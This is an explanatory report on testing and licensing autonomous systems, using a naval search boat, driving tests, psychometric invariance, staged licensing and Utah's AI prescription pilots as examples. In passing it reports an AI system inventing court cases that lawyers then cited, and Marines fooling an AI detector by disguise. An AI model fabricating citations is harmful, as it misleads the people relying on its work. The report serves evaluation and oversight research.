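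The result seems to depend on which partner is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did 0.46 standard deviations better than the stronger partner when that partner was the person, and 0.54 worse when it was the AI. Results varied widely around these averages, so we can't use them to predict how a particular boat and supervisor will do. The same paper describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Improving the machine's score when tested alone can therefore lower the joint score.

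How well people and AI perform together also depends on the task. Singh and Szajnfarber cite a study in which the same arrangement of people and AI did worse than AI alone at spotting fake reviews, but better than either alone at identifying birds.

So the navy can't use the crew's old score or the boat's solo score to rate the two together. It has to test the arrangement it plans to use, including who decides what and when one partner may overrule the other. If the navy tests the boat with a supervisor who must approve every report, and later lets the boat report unless the supervisor objects, it needs a new test, even if the software and supervisor are the same.

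If the navy compares the pair only with crews, it will probably see an improvement. It should also test the boat alone, because the boat might do better without the supervisor. That result alone wouldn't justify removing the supervisor, since the Brisbane missions suggest that a person's value may come from one bad day in six.

### Separating the contributions

Trials with and without each partner also provide a way to divide the credit. Suppose that in the time available a crew alone finds 12 contacts, the boat alone finds 14, and together they find 18. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that Porter and colleagues suggest adapting, averages what each partner adds over every order in which they could have joined:

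- The crew adds 12 if it comes first and 4 if it joins the boat, for an average of 8.
- The boat adds 14 if it comes first and 6 if it joins the crew, for an average of 10.

The two values add up to 18, so the method divides all the credit. But it doesn't show what the navy would lose by withdrawing the crew, which is four contacts, not eight. The method also needs results from many missions for every combination of partners. There are 15 combinations for one supervisor and three boats, and 2,047 for one supervisor and ten boats. Some, such as a supervisor with no boats, make little sense.

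The partner's personality and habits may matter as much as skill. Porter and colleagues recommend a variant of matched-pairs designs, in which testers choose people who differ in traits likely to affect the teamwork and run them through conditions that are as similar as possible. These invented results show why:

| Average contacts found | Supervisor who checks often | Supervisor who rarely checks | Average |
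|---|---|---|---|
| Software A | 17 | 12 | 14.5 |
| Software B | 14 | 15 | 14.5 |

The two versions of the software have the same average, but A performs better with an attentive supervisor and B with an inattentive one. If the navy had tested A only with attentive supervisors and B only with inattentive ones, it would have chosen A without realising how badly A performs with an inattentive supervisor. Operational tests usually take whichever operators are available and make little effort to control who does which trial. Such control is difficult because testers may not know beforehand which traits matter. Assertiveness is an obvious candidate, but Porter and colleagues warn that even an unlikely trait such as height could affect a team.

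Sports statisticians have long had to rate individuals from team results. Porter and colleagues cite one method, by Duch, Waitzman and Amaral, that credits footballers for their part in passing moves that end in a shot. A navy could similarly trace each correct report back through the camera that first saw the object, the software that flagged it and the supervisor who confirmed it. These methods need good measures of intermediate outcomes, which are plentiful in sport but poorly defined in military missions. They would also give no credit for keeping the fishing boats away unless someone recorded it.

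Measures from team research assess the teamwork itself. Wojton and colleagues sort them into measures of what the team can do, how its members interact and what they achieve. Interaction measures include how much the partners trust one another, whether they shift work to a partner with time to spare, and whether they step in when they should. Testers could also check whether each partner has accurate information about the other. If the boat doesn't report a ferry because its record shows that the supervisor has already seen it, testers can ask the supervisor whether the record is correct. This check matters even when a team finds every contact, because a team that does so despite several errors in this information may have been lucky.

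These measures do not yet form a standard test. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) reviewed the field in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* and found no agreed set. Some of the measures they list are simple enough to use anyway. Robot attention demand is the share of task time that a person spends dealing with one robot, and its inverse, fan-out, estimates how many robots that person can handle. A boat that needs six minutes of attention per hour has a demand of 0.1 and a fan-out of ten. That estimate assumes the boats need help at different times. If a squall obscures the view of all ten boats' cameras at once, the supervisor can still help only one boat at a time, so the navy should measure fan-out in bad weather as well as good.

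## What does passing an operator's test prove about a machine?

Naming 18 of 20 silhouettes may be enough to put a person on watch, but the examination was never the navy's only reason for trusting the lookout. This is the main objection to qualifying an autonomous boat on the same score. The navy might still consider it because the examination takes an afternoon, whereas comparing the boat with crews can take hundreds of missions.

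### The sixteen-year-old driver

Porter and colleagues explain the objection with the example of a sixteen-year-old taking a driving test. The examiner briefly checks the candidate's eyesight and then watches them drive, but doesn't check whether they can tell a shadow from a hole in the road. People share the basic processes of sight and movement, which evolution has made reliable in many settings, and anyone who has reached sixteen has used them every day. School has tested other abilities. The examiner also assumes that the candidate wants to stay alive. Porter and colleagues are less sure of a teenager's judgment, so they see a major part of the test as checking whether the candidate avoids foolish risks, such as turning into oncoming traffic.

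An examiner can't assume any of this about a self-driving car. The argument runs as follows:

- A driving test checks only a few of the abilities that safe driving requires.
- A pass is good evidence about a person because we already have other evidence of most of the remaining abilities.
- We don't have that other evidence about a machine.
- Therefore a pass is much weaker evidence that a machine can drive safely.

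According to UMTRI (2015), the University of Michigan's transport research institute, most driving tests check vision, knowledge of the rules and physical driving skills, partly because people differ in all three. The vision test takes place indoors under static conditions, so it can show that someone needs glasses, but not that they would recognise a cyclist at dusk. A test designed to find differences between people can safely leave out the abilities they share, but a machine may lack any of those abilities.

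Licensing authorities don't rely entirely on what they know about people in general. They set a minimum age as a rough substitute for testing maturity, so a twelve-year-old who could pass every part of the test still can't have a licence.

For some machines, we have other evidence besides a test result. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, which is far better evidence than any driving test. And if a machine is simple enough, engineers can predict what it will do without testing every case. Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close. We understand the mine well enough to know that it can't tell a valid target from an invalid one, but to know whether the robot can, we would have to find out how it recognises people. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that is both new and complicated, such as the search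 boat, because an examination result might be most of the evidence the navy has.

A basic test can still be worth giving, because a failure would be useful to know about even if a pass proved little. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, has proposed one for self-driving cars. According to Fortune (2024), Liu accepted that no test could prevent all crashes, but thought any company ready for large-scale service should pass easily. A car that can't manage an ordinary junction, for example, shouldn't carry passengers.

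The problem of untested abilities has already arisen in law. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) discusses the bar examination, which GPT-4 passed to wide publicity. A federal judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. The examiners don't check whether candidates invent cases, presumably because law graduates hardly ever do. We don't know that the examination result influenced these three lawyers, but it would have been a mistake to take it as proof that the software could do legal research.

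### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Psychologists have a similar problem when they give one test to two groups of people. They want the test to have measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change the score we expect.

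Suppose that a lookout and a classifier are equally good at recognising vessels at sea. In an examination with 20 silhouette cards, the lookout names 17 correctly, but the classifier names all 20 because its developers trained it on the same cards. The examination is not invariant, because equally able candidates score differently on it. If the two had scored the same, the classifier would probably be worse at recognising vessels at sea.

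Nobody can observe an ability directly, so researchers estimate how closely the answers depend on it. A simple model is

X = α + λξ + ε

where α is a baseline, ε is noise and λ, called the loading, is the strength of the connection between the ability and the answer. If researchers put the scores and the ability on a standard scale, λ² is the share of the variation in answers that the ability explains.

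Sühr and colleagues examine a personality-test statement meant to measure open-mindedness. People say how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. The statement's loading measures how strongly the answers are tied to open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people it was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variation in their answers (0.60²). The researchers then gave the whole 60-statement test to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times. The loading fell to 0.25, and open-mindedness explained only about 6 percent of the variation. GPT-4 also gave the same answer to 18 of the statements every time, so the researchers had to leave those out.

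A hundred sets of answers from one model are not the same as answers from a hundred people, and Sühr and colleagues accept that the comparison is open to dispute. But Meyer and colleagues found a similar result across 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, according to *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of language models. Such questionnaires often ask about a trait in both directions, for example with "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, and the correlations between their answers to the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation among people and 81 to 90 percent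 among models.

Personality questionnaires show that a machine can get a normal-looking score on a test that is mostly measuring something else, such as a habit of agreeing. A lookout's examination is very different, since each question has a right answer and that habit wouldn't help.

Strict measurement invariance may be too much to ask. *GYROval* describes a dispute among researchers who compare cultures, some of whom consider it an excessive requirement, and notes that a well-known index of human values doesn't meet it across countries. A navy could settle for a more practical check, which is whether the examination predicts performance at sea equally well for people and for machines. These are invented results:

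| Silhouettes named, out of 20 | Contacts found by lookouts with that score | Contacts found by autonomous boats with that score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 18 | 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 18 | 15 |

If the navy wants lookouts who will find 16 contacts, a pass mark of 18 silhouettes works well. The same pass mark would be useless for selecting boats, because the only boat that finds 16 contacts fails the examination.

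In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether human tests of sexism, racism and morality work on 17 language models. The models' scores were moderately stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but they were not a valid guide to how the models behaved in practical tasks. The researchers concluded that the tests can't be used on language models without adaptation. Getting the same score on a repeated test therefore doesn't prove that the score is useful.

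This check may be hard for the navy to do because it can examine hundreds of lookouts but may have only one model of boat, which gives it one row of the table. It could add rows by testing earlier versions of the software. The examination might also help the navy choose between boats, even if the human pass mark means nothing for them. Sühr and colleagues accept that standard tests often rank AI models consistently when the models learned from the same data, although the scores can change a good deal from one set of questions to another.

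### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. In both cases, an examiner who looks only at the marks will misjudge the student's competence.

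A tester can underrate a machine, just as they can underrate the anxious student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers may give people instructions and practice questions but give a model neither, and that a model may fail only because it can't answer in the required format. The search boat's classifier might be very good at recognising real ships but still fail the silhouette examination, because it learned from colour photographs and the cards are black and white.

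For a navy about to qualify the boat, overrating it is the more dangerous mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why a short examination works for people. People misunderstand a subject in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a few questions to discover the mistake. A good examination is a set of questions chosen so that anyone with one of the usual misunderstandings will get at least one wrong.

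An operator's test is valid for a machine only if the machine misunderstands things in the ways people do. Otherwise, the machine could answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* calls this "potemkin understanding," after the fake villages of Russian legend.

To see how common it was, they asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

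- When a model had to write an example that met certain conditions, it failed 40 percent of the time.
- When it had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, it also failed 40 percent of the time.
- When it had to say whether an example fitted, it was wrong about 28 percent of the time. Guessing would have been wrong half the time.

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but, when asked to use it, produced words that didn't rhyme. It then recognised that they didn't rhyme. The researchers also simulated a longer examination that required several correct judgments about examples as well as a correct definition, but models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions.

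These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are poor evidence about current models. The experiment also had no human comparison group. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but many people who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one. But the reasoning about when an examination is valid doesn't depend on the exact failure rates.

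A good score does support a narrower conclusion. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of examination questions can be expected to score about 95 percent on other questions from the same source. If the cards were a random sample of the navy's silhouettes and the developers had never seen them, a boat that names 18 of 20 will probably name roughly nine in ten of the rest. But the navy wants to know whether the boat will find a raft in the rain. With a human lookout, the navy infers this from the card score by relying on what it knows about people.

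A DARPA trial shows what can happen without that knowledge. The agency's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of troops. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from a book by defence analyst Paul Scharre. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed, and all of them succeeded because they no longer looked like people walking.

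A sentry who had trained only on walking soldiers would probably have caught some of the Marines, since people know that a person who moves oddly is still a person. However well the detector did, more tests with walking Marines would not have revealed its weakness. Scharre describes the error as "mistaking performance for competence". But the result came from one detector on one day, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not show what AI could do even in 2023.

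### Ten lookouts or ten copies

Suppose ten lookouts each fail on 5 percent of missions, independently of one another. The navy replaces them with ten copies of a program that has a single fault, which low sun triggers in all the copies at once on 5 percent of missions. Any individual lookout or copy has the same failure rate, but the two groups behave very differently:

| | Ten independent lookouts | Ten copies with one fault |
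|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per mission | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missions on which nobody fails | 60% | 95% |
| Missions on which at least half fail | 0.006% | 5% |
| Missions on which all ten fail | About one in 10 trillion | 5% |

The copies are better for some jobs. If ten boats have to guard a harbour mouth and one gap would let an intruder through, the lookouts would leave a gap on 40 percent of missions and the copies on 5 percent. But if the navy needs only six of the ten boats to be working, the lookouts would fail about once in 16,000 missions and the copies once in 20.

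Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Lookouts from the same school may share bad habits, and fog affects all of them, but ten boats spread across a bay won't all have the sun in their cameras at the same moment. Even a small overlap in failures makes a large difference. Suppose each boat fails on 5 percent of missions, including 1 percent on which all ten fail together, and their other failures are independent. At least five boats will then fail on the same mission about 1 percent of the time, more than 150 times as often as if all their failures were independent.

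Sparrow and colleagues expect machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force. The consequences could be much worse than missed barrels. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an autonomous weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type do the same. Software errors, unfamiliar surroundings or an enemy could cause this. An enemy who discovers what triggers a fault will try to trigger it on far more than 5 percent of missions. A disguise that works on one copy of a detector will probably work on them all, whereas a второй human sentry may catch someone who sneaked past the first.

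The navy also learns less from examining ten copies of a program than from examining ten lookouts, because the copies all run the same software. Once one copy has passed, the other nine results from the same examination show little except that the cameras work. The navy would learn more by testing each copy in different conditions. It could also buy software from two developers, although programs that learned from the same photographs may share some faults. An advantage of copies is that a single correction can fix all ten, whereas the navy would have to retrain lookouts one by one.

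### Can testers list what the examination leaves out?

Porter and colleagues do not want testers to throw out human examinations. They recommend starting with one, breaking the job down into smaller tasks, working out which abilities the examiner took for granted, and testing the machine on those explicitly. For the lookout's examination, the list might include these:

- A lookout recognises a person in the water. Testers could float dummies among the barrels.
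- A lookout knows that a barrel still exists when a wave hides it. Testers could count how often the boat reports the same barrel twice.
- A lookout who can't see will tell somebody. Testers could smear a camera lens with salt and check whether the boat reports a problem.
- A lookout doesn't want to hit a rock. Testers could put a soft obstacle on the boat's quickest route.

This answers much of the objection, because the navy no longer has to assume whatever it has tested. But it makes the examination long. To show with 95 percent confidence that the boat fails less than 5 percent of the time at one of these tasks, the testers need 59 trials without a failure. Forty tasks would need 2,360 trials, although a single mission could include several.

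The answer is less convincing for gaps that nobody has thought of. People often don't notice abilities they use without effort, so even experts will leave some off the list. The National Academies consider it certain that AI models in service will encounter conditions that were missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Sparrow and colleagues point out that testers probably don't know how often each combination of conditions will occur, so they can't solve this by choosing missions at random.

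A test can also miss a gap in an ability that is on the list. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to detect the edge of the road. In many places the ground rises at the edge because of a kerb or a bank, and a car trained and tested there may learn to look for the rise. It would pass every time, but would drive off a cliff on a mountain road. Testers couldn't tell from that site whether the car was detecting the edge or the rise. Similarly, tests on cleared ground in Virginia didn't reveal the helicopter software's trouble with desert bushes.

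Porter and colleagues want testers to find gaps like this by working out what information a system uses, predicting what it will do in a new situation, and checking the prediction. A wrong prediction shows that the testers have misunderstood the system, even if the system did better than expected. For the car, testers would predict that it stops at every kind of edge, then safely test it at one where the ground falls away. This method can uncover gaps that nobody had listed, but it requires access to the system. Porter and colleagues report that some developers refused to explain how their systems made decisions or to let testers install recording equipment.

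Testers can at least estimate the chance that the next mission will produce a new kind of failure, using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during their wartime code-breaking. The chance is roughly the number of kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of missions. Suppose 200 missions have revealed nine kinds of failure, six of which occurred only once. The chance of a new kind is then about 3 percent (6 ÷ 200). This estimate holds only if the next mission resembles the first 200, so it doesn't apply if an enemy is looking for new ways to fool the boat. It also doesn't show how serious the new failure would be.

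Armed forces already accept some equipment on evidence that goes beyond testing. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of systems that contain explosives or other energetic materials, which go into service after analysis shows that the chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm a figure that low. They suggest building a similar case for autonomous systems from all the available evidence. That will be harder, because engineers understand explosives much better than they understand how a large neural network recognises a swimmer. For now, the navy can reduce the number of unknown gaps by limiting where the boat goes and what it does there, or by qualifying it in stages.

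## Can an autonomous system be qualified in stages, as people are?

A new naval officer first stands watch beside someone experienced, then alone in open water, and gets harder jobs, such as taking a warship through a crowded strait, after doing the easier ones well. Three proposals would qualify autonomous systems in similar stages, but without using human performance scores. The navy would still have to test the abilities it takes for granted in people, but it could test them for one job at a time and use the search boat for that job while testing it for others.

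### A licence with limits

The earliest of the three, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, is *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016). It starts with the driver's licence and describes a licence as permission to do certain things in certain environments. A car licence, for example, doesn't cover buses or motorcycles. The licensing authority grants it on evidence such as the applicant's age, a road test and any earlier driving record, without requiring proof that the driver will never crash. A licence for an autonomous system would likewise specify its missions, its environments and how people will use it.

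The process has four steps:

1. The developers and testers state a claim, such as "the drone will not hit obstacles", and divide it into smaller claims, such as "the drone detects buildings in flight".
2. They collect evidence for each claim. It can include test results, mathematical proofs about the code, comparisons of the drone's behaviour with what testers predicted, and its record in similar conditions.
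3. They write an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.
4. The authority licenses the drone for the missions and conditions in which the argument is convincing. If that is enough to be useful, the drone goes into service, and its record there becomes evidence for a wider licence.

Testers may be tempted to skip the third step. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, warns that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". Five hundred hours without a collision hardly support a claim that the drone can avoid power lines if it flew them all over open desert.

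Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Strong wind pushes it off its path and makes its speed estimates less accurate, which is most dangerous near trees and utility poles. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences could add stronger winds or obstacles, but not both. The combination would need a further licence, because a drone that copes with each difficulty separately may still hit an obstacle in strong wind.

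To score the drone, testers need what the framework calls a normative oracle, which combines an answer key, a grader and a score. The answer key doesn't have to contain the best decision. Choosing a good path across rough ground may be hard, but it is easy to tell that getting stuck is a bad result. The framework was less developed on how to combine licences for separate parts, such as a camera system and a route planner, into one for the whole machine. Tate and colleagues found few concrete methods for this even in research on safety, the most advanced part of the field.

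### The medical resident

Some systems are too dangerous to test fully in the real world and too hard to simulate convincingly. Porter and colleagues give the example of a robot neurosurgeon and point out that hospitals already have this problem with human trainees. A medical resident begins with low-risk tasks while an experienced doctor watches and asks what the resident would do about the riskier parts of a case. As the resident shows competence, the doctor supervises the easy tasks less closely and lets the resident try harder ones under supervision.

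Porter and colleagues call the version for machines graded autonomy with limited capability fielding. The developers build all the capabilities first. Testers then certify the least risky capability that is useful by itself, and the armed forces use the system only for that. During this use, the system records "shadow" decisions, which are what it would have done if allowed to use its other capabilities.

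For example, an autonomous fighter might begin with reconnaissance only. On each flight, it would record which enemy equipment it would have jammed and when. If reviewers found those choices sound, the air force could let it jam real targets, at first only with a person's approval each time.

The analogy with residents is loose because residents learn between stages. Porter and colleagues point out that the machine doesn't have to, and its software can stay frozen while reviewers collect evidence about it. A resident who isn't ready in March may be ready by June, but frozen software won't improve. If it fails, the developers have to change it, and some of the evidence already collected won't apply to the new version.

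### One task at a time

The September 2025 guidebook from the Department of Defense describes a more general method, task-based certification. Testers divide a mission into tasks and subtasks, build realistic scenarios that include threats and unexpected events, and choose measures such as accuracy, time and safety. They run the scenarios, adjust the system or the scenarios, and run them again. Testers then certify the system only for the tasks it performs well enough.

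The guidebook compares this with how human operators earn certifications during training, and contrasts it with checking each written requirement separately. A boat could meet 40 requirements about camera resolution, turning circle and message format and still be unable to search a bay.

The guidebook sensibly warns that realistic scenarios take time, equipment and expert help, and that scores for complex decisions may be partly subjective. The method also assumes that the system will improve and take on more tasks, which some systems never need to do. The guidebook calls for certification standards to evolve as well, so two boats certified two years apart may have passed different tests. Each certificate should therefore state which edition of the standard was used.

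### A licence for the search boat

The resident's model suits the search boat well, because its tasks differ so much in risk. These stages and numbers are invented:

| Stage | What the boat may do | Who checks it | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report contacts by day in low waves, while an officer ashore steers | The officer approves every report | At least 16 contacts on 45 of 50 searches, few false alarms, and sound shadow choices of course |
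| 2 | Steer itself in a closed square without traffic | A supervisor can stop it | 100 searches without a grounding or a close pass to a floating dummy |
| 3 | Steer itself among other vessels | A supervisor can stop it | 300 searches in which experienced captains accept how it gave way |
| 4 | Search beyond radio range | Officers review its records afterwards | – |

Reporting is the first stage because a false report usually wastes an hour, while a wrong turn can kill someone. Missing a raft can also be fatal, so in this stage the officer has to watch the video as well as read the reports. Searches at night and in rough water would need separate certificates. Even 300 clean searches are far too few to rule out rare disasters, which is one reason to keep a supervisor in the third stage.

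However, supervision does not necessarily make a stage easier to certify. Tate expects that certifying real-time teamwork with people will take a more sophisticated argument than certifying full autonomy, because testers have to cover the person, the machine and everything that can go wrong between them.

The navy should also decide beforehand what will suspend the licence. If the waves rise above the limit, the boat stops searching until they drop, then resumes without a review. If it finds fewer than 16 contacts on three of its last ten searches, it goes back a stage. If it passes close to a swimmer without reporting them, the navy suspends every boat with that software until someone finds the cause. A change to the software or cameras suspends the licence until the testers have repeated the relevant tests.

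Someone has to enforce these rules, and a commander who urgently needs the boat would be a poor choice. Some American defence boards that review weapon and software safety already act much like licensing authorities, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, but their work is poorly integrated with other testing.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began a real experiment of this kind in October 2026, with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The company, Nolla Health, may treat only adults, and only with creams and other topical medicines. Its system chooses from treatment plans that were approved beforehand and may not treat severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

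- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This takes at least eight weeks.
- After that, physicians review only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a physician.

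Accounts of the last stage differ on how often prescriptions are reviewed. ABC News reports monthly reviews of a 10 percent sample, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly reviews of a sample. With monthly reviews, a new fault could affect patients for four weeks before a physician looks at any of the cases. A small sample can also miss the fault altogether. If ten of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a 10 percent sample has about a 35 percent chance of including none of them.

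To reach the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95 percent of the time, cause no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations before the launch. If the true agreement rate is 96 percent and the state checks one prescription for each of the first 100 patients, the system would still miss the 95 percent target about one time in five by chance.

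It is also hard to know how much skill 95 percent represents. If nine patients in ten needed the same cream, a program that prescribed it to everybody would score 90 percent. Stopping after a serious adverse event is sensible, but that rule is an even weaker test of skill, because creams for mild acne seldom cause such events, whoever chooses them.

The choice of acne was cautious, but people can disagree about which tasks are low-risk. In January 2026, Utah had let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The programme covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a fresh judgment about doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and complained that nobody had consulted it.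 In April it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. That safeguard is reasonable if the system recognises those cases, so someone has to test that skill too. The pilot continued, and Nolla worked with the medical board before its own launch. The navy could avoid a similar argument by asking experienced lookouts which part of a search is easiest before it defines its stages.

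In Doctronic's pilot, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, however well the system had done with other classes, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The search boat should likewise be tested with rafts even if it has a good record with barrels.

The legal terms are stricter than those of most professional licences. Utah's AI office can grant such an agreement only with the agency that regulates the profession, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's written proposal. All parties must sign any change to the proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Under the state law in FindLaw's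 *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, a participant that breaks its agreement can lose its place immediately.

An expiry date is a particularly good idea for a machine, because anyone who wants to keep using it must then show that it still works. But Utah can relax only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

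### What would have happened next?

Shadow decisions are easy and safe to collect, but nobody acts on them. Suppose that at 10:05 the officer steers the search boat north and the software records that it would have gone east. By 10:10 the boat is somewhere the software would not have taken it, and the software's next recorded decision starts from that position. The record contains hundreds of individual decisions but doesn't show how the software would conduct a complete search.

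Small errors can be hard to see in such a record. If the software would have steered two degrees too far to port, each decision would look almost right, because the officer keeps the boat on course. With nobody correcting it, the boat would be about 320 metres off its track after five nautical miles, which could put it on a sandbank. The record also can't show how other people would have reacted. A ferry captain who saw the boat turn east might have slowed down or turned into its path.

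The problem is smaller for perception. Whether a grey shape is a barrel doesn't depend on what the boat does next, so testers can compare the software's answer with the truth. In the Utah pilot, physicians can compare the system's choice with their own, but if they replace the cream it chose with another, they never find out how well the first would have worked.

Reviewers can learn more from the record if they also know what information the software used, as in the example of the car that looked for rising ground at the edge of the road. Tate describes a real case in which Nvidia's self-steering program, PilotNet, barely used the road surface and relied on features that marked where the road was not.

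Porter and colleagues propose an intermediate stage between shadow decisions and full independence. In their fighter example, good shadow decisions lead to a stage in which a person approves each use, and those uses have real consequences. The closed square serves the same purpose for the search boat. Good shadow courses would be enough to let it steer among floating dummies, but not among ferries.

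### A different boat in the morning

A qualified lookout is still the same person the next day, even if tired, but a search boat can get new software the night after it passes its test. The update might improve the boat's recognition of rafts but delay its reports by a second, and the route planner, though unchanged, might then turn the boat too late.

Tate and colleagues describe a "double effort" after design changes, because the system must be changed and then licensed again. The new licence may be narrower than the old one. The problem is greater for systems that keep learning in service, because they can change without an update. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues say that such a system is unlikely to keep the performance and limitations it had when it was first certified, and will need continuous certification. If its performance declines, it may be possible to reset it to an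 earlier version, which can't be done with a human lookout who has developed bad habits.

The usual reply is regression testing, which repeats old tests to check that a change has not damaged anything that used to work. For the boat's classifier, testers could run 10,000 recorded images through the new version overnight and look at every answer that changed. But they can't fully retest the steering with recordings, for the same reason that they can't with shadow decisions, so the boat has to go out again or search a simulated sea. In 2020, Porter and colleagues saw no clear way to make regression testing thorough, cheap and quick for AI systems, and recommended basing the amount of testing on the risk.

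New hardware can matter as much as new code. A boat can get new cameras in an afternoon, whereas a person, as Porter and colleagues put it, never wakes up with a completely different pair of eyes. They suggest that testers deliberately swap a sensor, then measure how much performance drops and how much time and data the software needs to recover. If two boats find the same number of contacts, but one needs a week to adapt to a new camera and the other needs six months, the navy should know that before choosing between them.

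One licence also covers every copy of the software. A navy that wants ten human lookouts has to examine ten people, but if it licenses one version of the boat's software, ten boats can start work the next day. They will collect evidence ten times as fast as one boat, provided they work in different places and weather. But promoting the software to the next stage too early puts ten unready boats to sea. The navy could reduce this risk by installing each update on one boat first and comparing it with the other nine. It should also inspect each boat, since a fault such as a crooked camera may affect only one. Countries likewise license drivers and inspect cars.

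Monitoring in the field can catch some of what retesting misses. Tate and colleagues suggest that a monitor could compare a system's decisions with the normative standard and trigger a "recall" if the two start to diverge. Other monitors take control immediately. The U.S. Air Force has been developing software that takes over from a drone's less tested program if it enters forbidden conditions. For the search boat, the fallback might be to stop the engines, which is safe in an empty square but may not be in a shipping lane.

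A monitor is software that can fail, so it needs a test too. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder system. Developers had merged a check for misaligned data packets into the routine that handled them, but they set no standard for the new routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

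### Will the boat ever be ready?

Growth curves offer a way to estimate when a system will be good enough for its next stage. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends plotting measures such as major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, then fitting a statistical model to predict future performance. Engineers have long done this for the reliability of hardware. One common model is

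N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the total number of failures after t missions, λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer.

Suppose the search boat has 20 failures in its first 100 missions and 40 in its first 400, while its developers correct faults as they find them. Then β is 0.5 and λ is 2, and the failure rate after t missions is 1 ÷ √t. The rate was 10 percent after 100 missions and is 5 percent after 400. If the next stage requires 2 percent, the boat will need about 2,500 missions in total. A programme office that had planned to move on after 600 missions would need more time, better engineers or a less ambitious licence.

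The prediction assumes that the developers will keep finding and fixing faults as successfully as before. It may be wrong if they replace the classifier, because the new one could have faults that the old one didn't. The curve also has to be based on observed failures, so it can be useful for predicting missed barrels, but not for predicting collisions with swimmers if the boat has never hit one.

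The guidebook also warns that most models ignore changes in the environment. Suppose the boat never improves but fails on 10 percent of missions in winter and 2 percent in summer. If testing runs from January to July, the curve will show a large improvement, and the navy may promote the boat shortly before autumn storms raise its failure rate again.

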